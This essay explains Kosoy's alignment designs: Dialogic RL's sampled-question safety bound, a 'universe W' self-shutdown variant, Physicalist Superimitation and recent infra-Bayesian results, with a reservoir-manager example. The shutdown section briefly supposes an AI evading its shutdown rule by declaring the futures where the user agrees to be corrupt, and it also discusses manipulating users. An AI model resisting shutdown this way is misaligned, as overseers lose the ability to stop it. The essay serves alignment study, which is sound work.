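To keep its dangerousness low without a good model of the user, the AI needs some knowledge that doesn't depend on its prior. Kosoy suggests treating the user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. The AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the user's answer to each, and then asks the question to test its prediction.

Suppose the AI predicts 300 answers in a row correctly. If its error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So the AI can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its error rate on questions from this distribution is below about 1 percent. This requires no assumptions about the manager's beliefs, as long as the answers don't drift during the test and the AI doesn't adjust its model to fit them. Kosoy would have the AI take an action only if it can use information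 of this kind to show that the action is safe, and otherwise follow the baseline.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that the questions came from. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a jammed gate, and the AI gets all of these wrong. It would still pass the test 74 percent of the time. When a gate does jam, nearly every question that matters will be about the jam. The AI could draw more of its questions from emergencies, but somebody would have to think of those emergencies first.

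A more serious objection follows from Kosoy's own point that observation can't rule out a counterargument that would change the user's answer. If people need to hear the arguments against an annotation before they can judge it, correctly predicting their answers isn't enough. She concluded that if debate is a necessary part of Dialogic RL, the bound on dangerousness seems infeasible.

Random sampling doesn't solve this. The AI could test the manager's answers against 300 randomly chosen rebuttals and conclude that few such rebuttals would change them. But the rebuttal that matters might be an unusually good argument that random sampling would almost never produce. A weaker guarantee might cover only the rebuttals that a debater could find in a given time, so it would depend on how good the debater was.

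### Universe W

Since any of these assumptions could be wrong, Kosoy later described a variant of Dialogic RL that adds a way for the AI to shut itself down. The AI's prior gives a small probability to "universe W", in which all its other assumptions are false and shutting down is far better than anything else it could do. The variant also assumes that the user understands the formal question "W?" perfectly without an annotation. If the AI thinks it likely enough that the user would answer "yes" at any uncorrupted moment in the future, it shuts down without waiting for the answer.

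Suppose the loss from shutting down unnecessarily is 0.1, because the manager would have to operate the gates alone, and the loss from carrying on in universe W is 99.9. The AI should then shut down if the probability of W is above 0.1/(0.1 + 99.9), or one in 1,000. This low threshold makes the AI cautious, but it may also make the AI hard to keep running. If the AI thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that the manager will sincerely answer "yes", the chance over 20 years is about one in 500. That is above the threshold, so the AI should shut down on the first day.

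An AI might try to escape the rule by deciding that the futures in which the user says "yes" are corrupt. Kosoy therefore wants corrupt futures to count in favour of shutdown too. She also wants the probability of W to rise whenever the AI notices a clear pattern that conflicts with its built-in assumptions, so that the AI can shut down even if nobody has noticed a problem.

None of this helps if the user would confirm W only after a catastrophe. Kosoy would prefer an AI that undid its actions before shutting down, but it is hard to specify what undoing means when the AI has, for example, emptied a reservoir. She presents the variant as a way to harden a system that should already be nearly safe.

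### The number of assumptions

One reader complained that the design has too many parts, and suggested looking for a proof that it is the general answer to some simpler formal question. Kosoy wasn't sure that alignment could be reduced to very simple assumptions. She replied by tracing each part to an assumption about the user or the world:

| Part of the design | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
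| Dialogue | The user is an agent that uses language |
| Quantilization, debate and censored answers | A small fraction of inputs can manipulate the user |
| Commitments and help with contradictions | Users have limited access to their own beliefs and values |
| Translation between F and ordinary language | The AI doesn't know in advance how the user communicates |
| Baseline policy | The environment isn't entirely secure |

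This is a reasonable defence of including each part, but a guarantee for the whole scheme would need every part to work. If each of the five rows independently had a 90 percent chance of being handled correctly, there would be a 59 percent chance that all five were.

Another criticism concerns a related scheme, in which an AI helps a person with a difficult task and must not make failure more likely. The person regularly estimates their chances of success and failure. The AI considers, for example, five courses of action that the person might have taken and picks the most promising, which can raise the risk of a disaster at most fivefold. A critic pointed out that this requires the person's estimates to be well calibrated. If the person estimates the risk at 1 percent, the AI can promise a risk of no more than 5 percent, but if the true risk is 10 percent, the limit is actually 50 percent.

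Kosoy agreed with a description of her method as solving the problem for people with many convenient properties and then removing those properties one at a time. The history of her delegation results fits this description. But calibration is hard to remove. A subjective regret bound holds even if the manager is badly calibrated, because it uses the manager's own probabilities. A policy that is best by those probabilities can still flood the valley, so the manager needs to be well calibrated.

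### Physicalist Superimitation

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), the protocol Kosoy proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, doesn't rely on questions. It is meant to work out the user's values from the user's policy, which covers what they would do in every situation as well as what they have done. The AI then pursues those values more effectively than the user could, for instance by running computations faster. In its simplest version, PSI has these steps:

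1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each.

Kosoy finds agents by measuring how well a policy pursues some goal, with a penalty for goals that are complicated to describe. This measure is also her answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour can't determine a utility function. A utility function that rewards whatever somebody does is about as complicated as the behaviour, so it explains nothing and scores badly. She conjectured that for an ideal agent, the utility function found this way would be essentially unique. The conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks other versions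 may be true.

The user is the agent in a tight causal loop with the AI when the AI starts, such as a person in the same room who can read its screen while it watches them through a camera. PSI considers only the user as they were before the AI influenced them, so the AI has no incentive to change what they want.

With PSI, an AI that knew each manager's whole policy could tell the calm manager from the worried one before any warning came, without asking. It would also avoid misleading annotations and manipulative questions. But it would have to find a person's policy inside a physical description of the world, and nobody knows how to do that in practice. And if the AI inferred the wrong values, the manager would have no answers to check.

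PSI is still informal. The argument that it would give the AI acceptable beliefs depends on a conjecture that two agents of a certain kind will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. It isn't clear that people are agents of this kind. It was also hard to represent the wish that certain computations should never run in the underlying theory, so PSI might have ignored a user who objected to simulations of suffering people. Kosoy considered this by far the biggest problem in the framework, and has since outlined a solution. She also says that the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much stronger than the case for PSI in particular.

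### Results since the 2023 overview

The published results from Kosoy's group mostly concern learning when no hypothesis is completely right. Her work on infra-Bayesian bandits proves regret bounds for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, when each hypothesis constrains the reward probabilities without fixing them. Her collaborator Alex Appel led a paper that extends such bounds to a broader class of decisions. The paper generalises what Kosoy calls a nearly universal theory of regret for episodic learning, in which the agent repeatedly starts again.

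Another paper introduces "ambiguous online learning", where a learner may give several predictions for the same question. The learner is correct if at least one prediction is right and none was predictably wrong. At the reservoir, an AI that couldn't tell whether the manager would give releasing water a value of 0.5 or 0.8 could predict both, instead of choosing one with false certainty.

These results are about general problems of learning and decision-making and don't involve a user who answers formal questions. Kosoy also reports progress on metacognitive agents, the framework that would let an AI act on computations its user can only refer to. But she wrote in a later note on her overview that an in-depth analysis was still pending.
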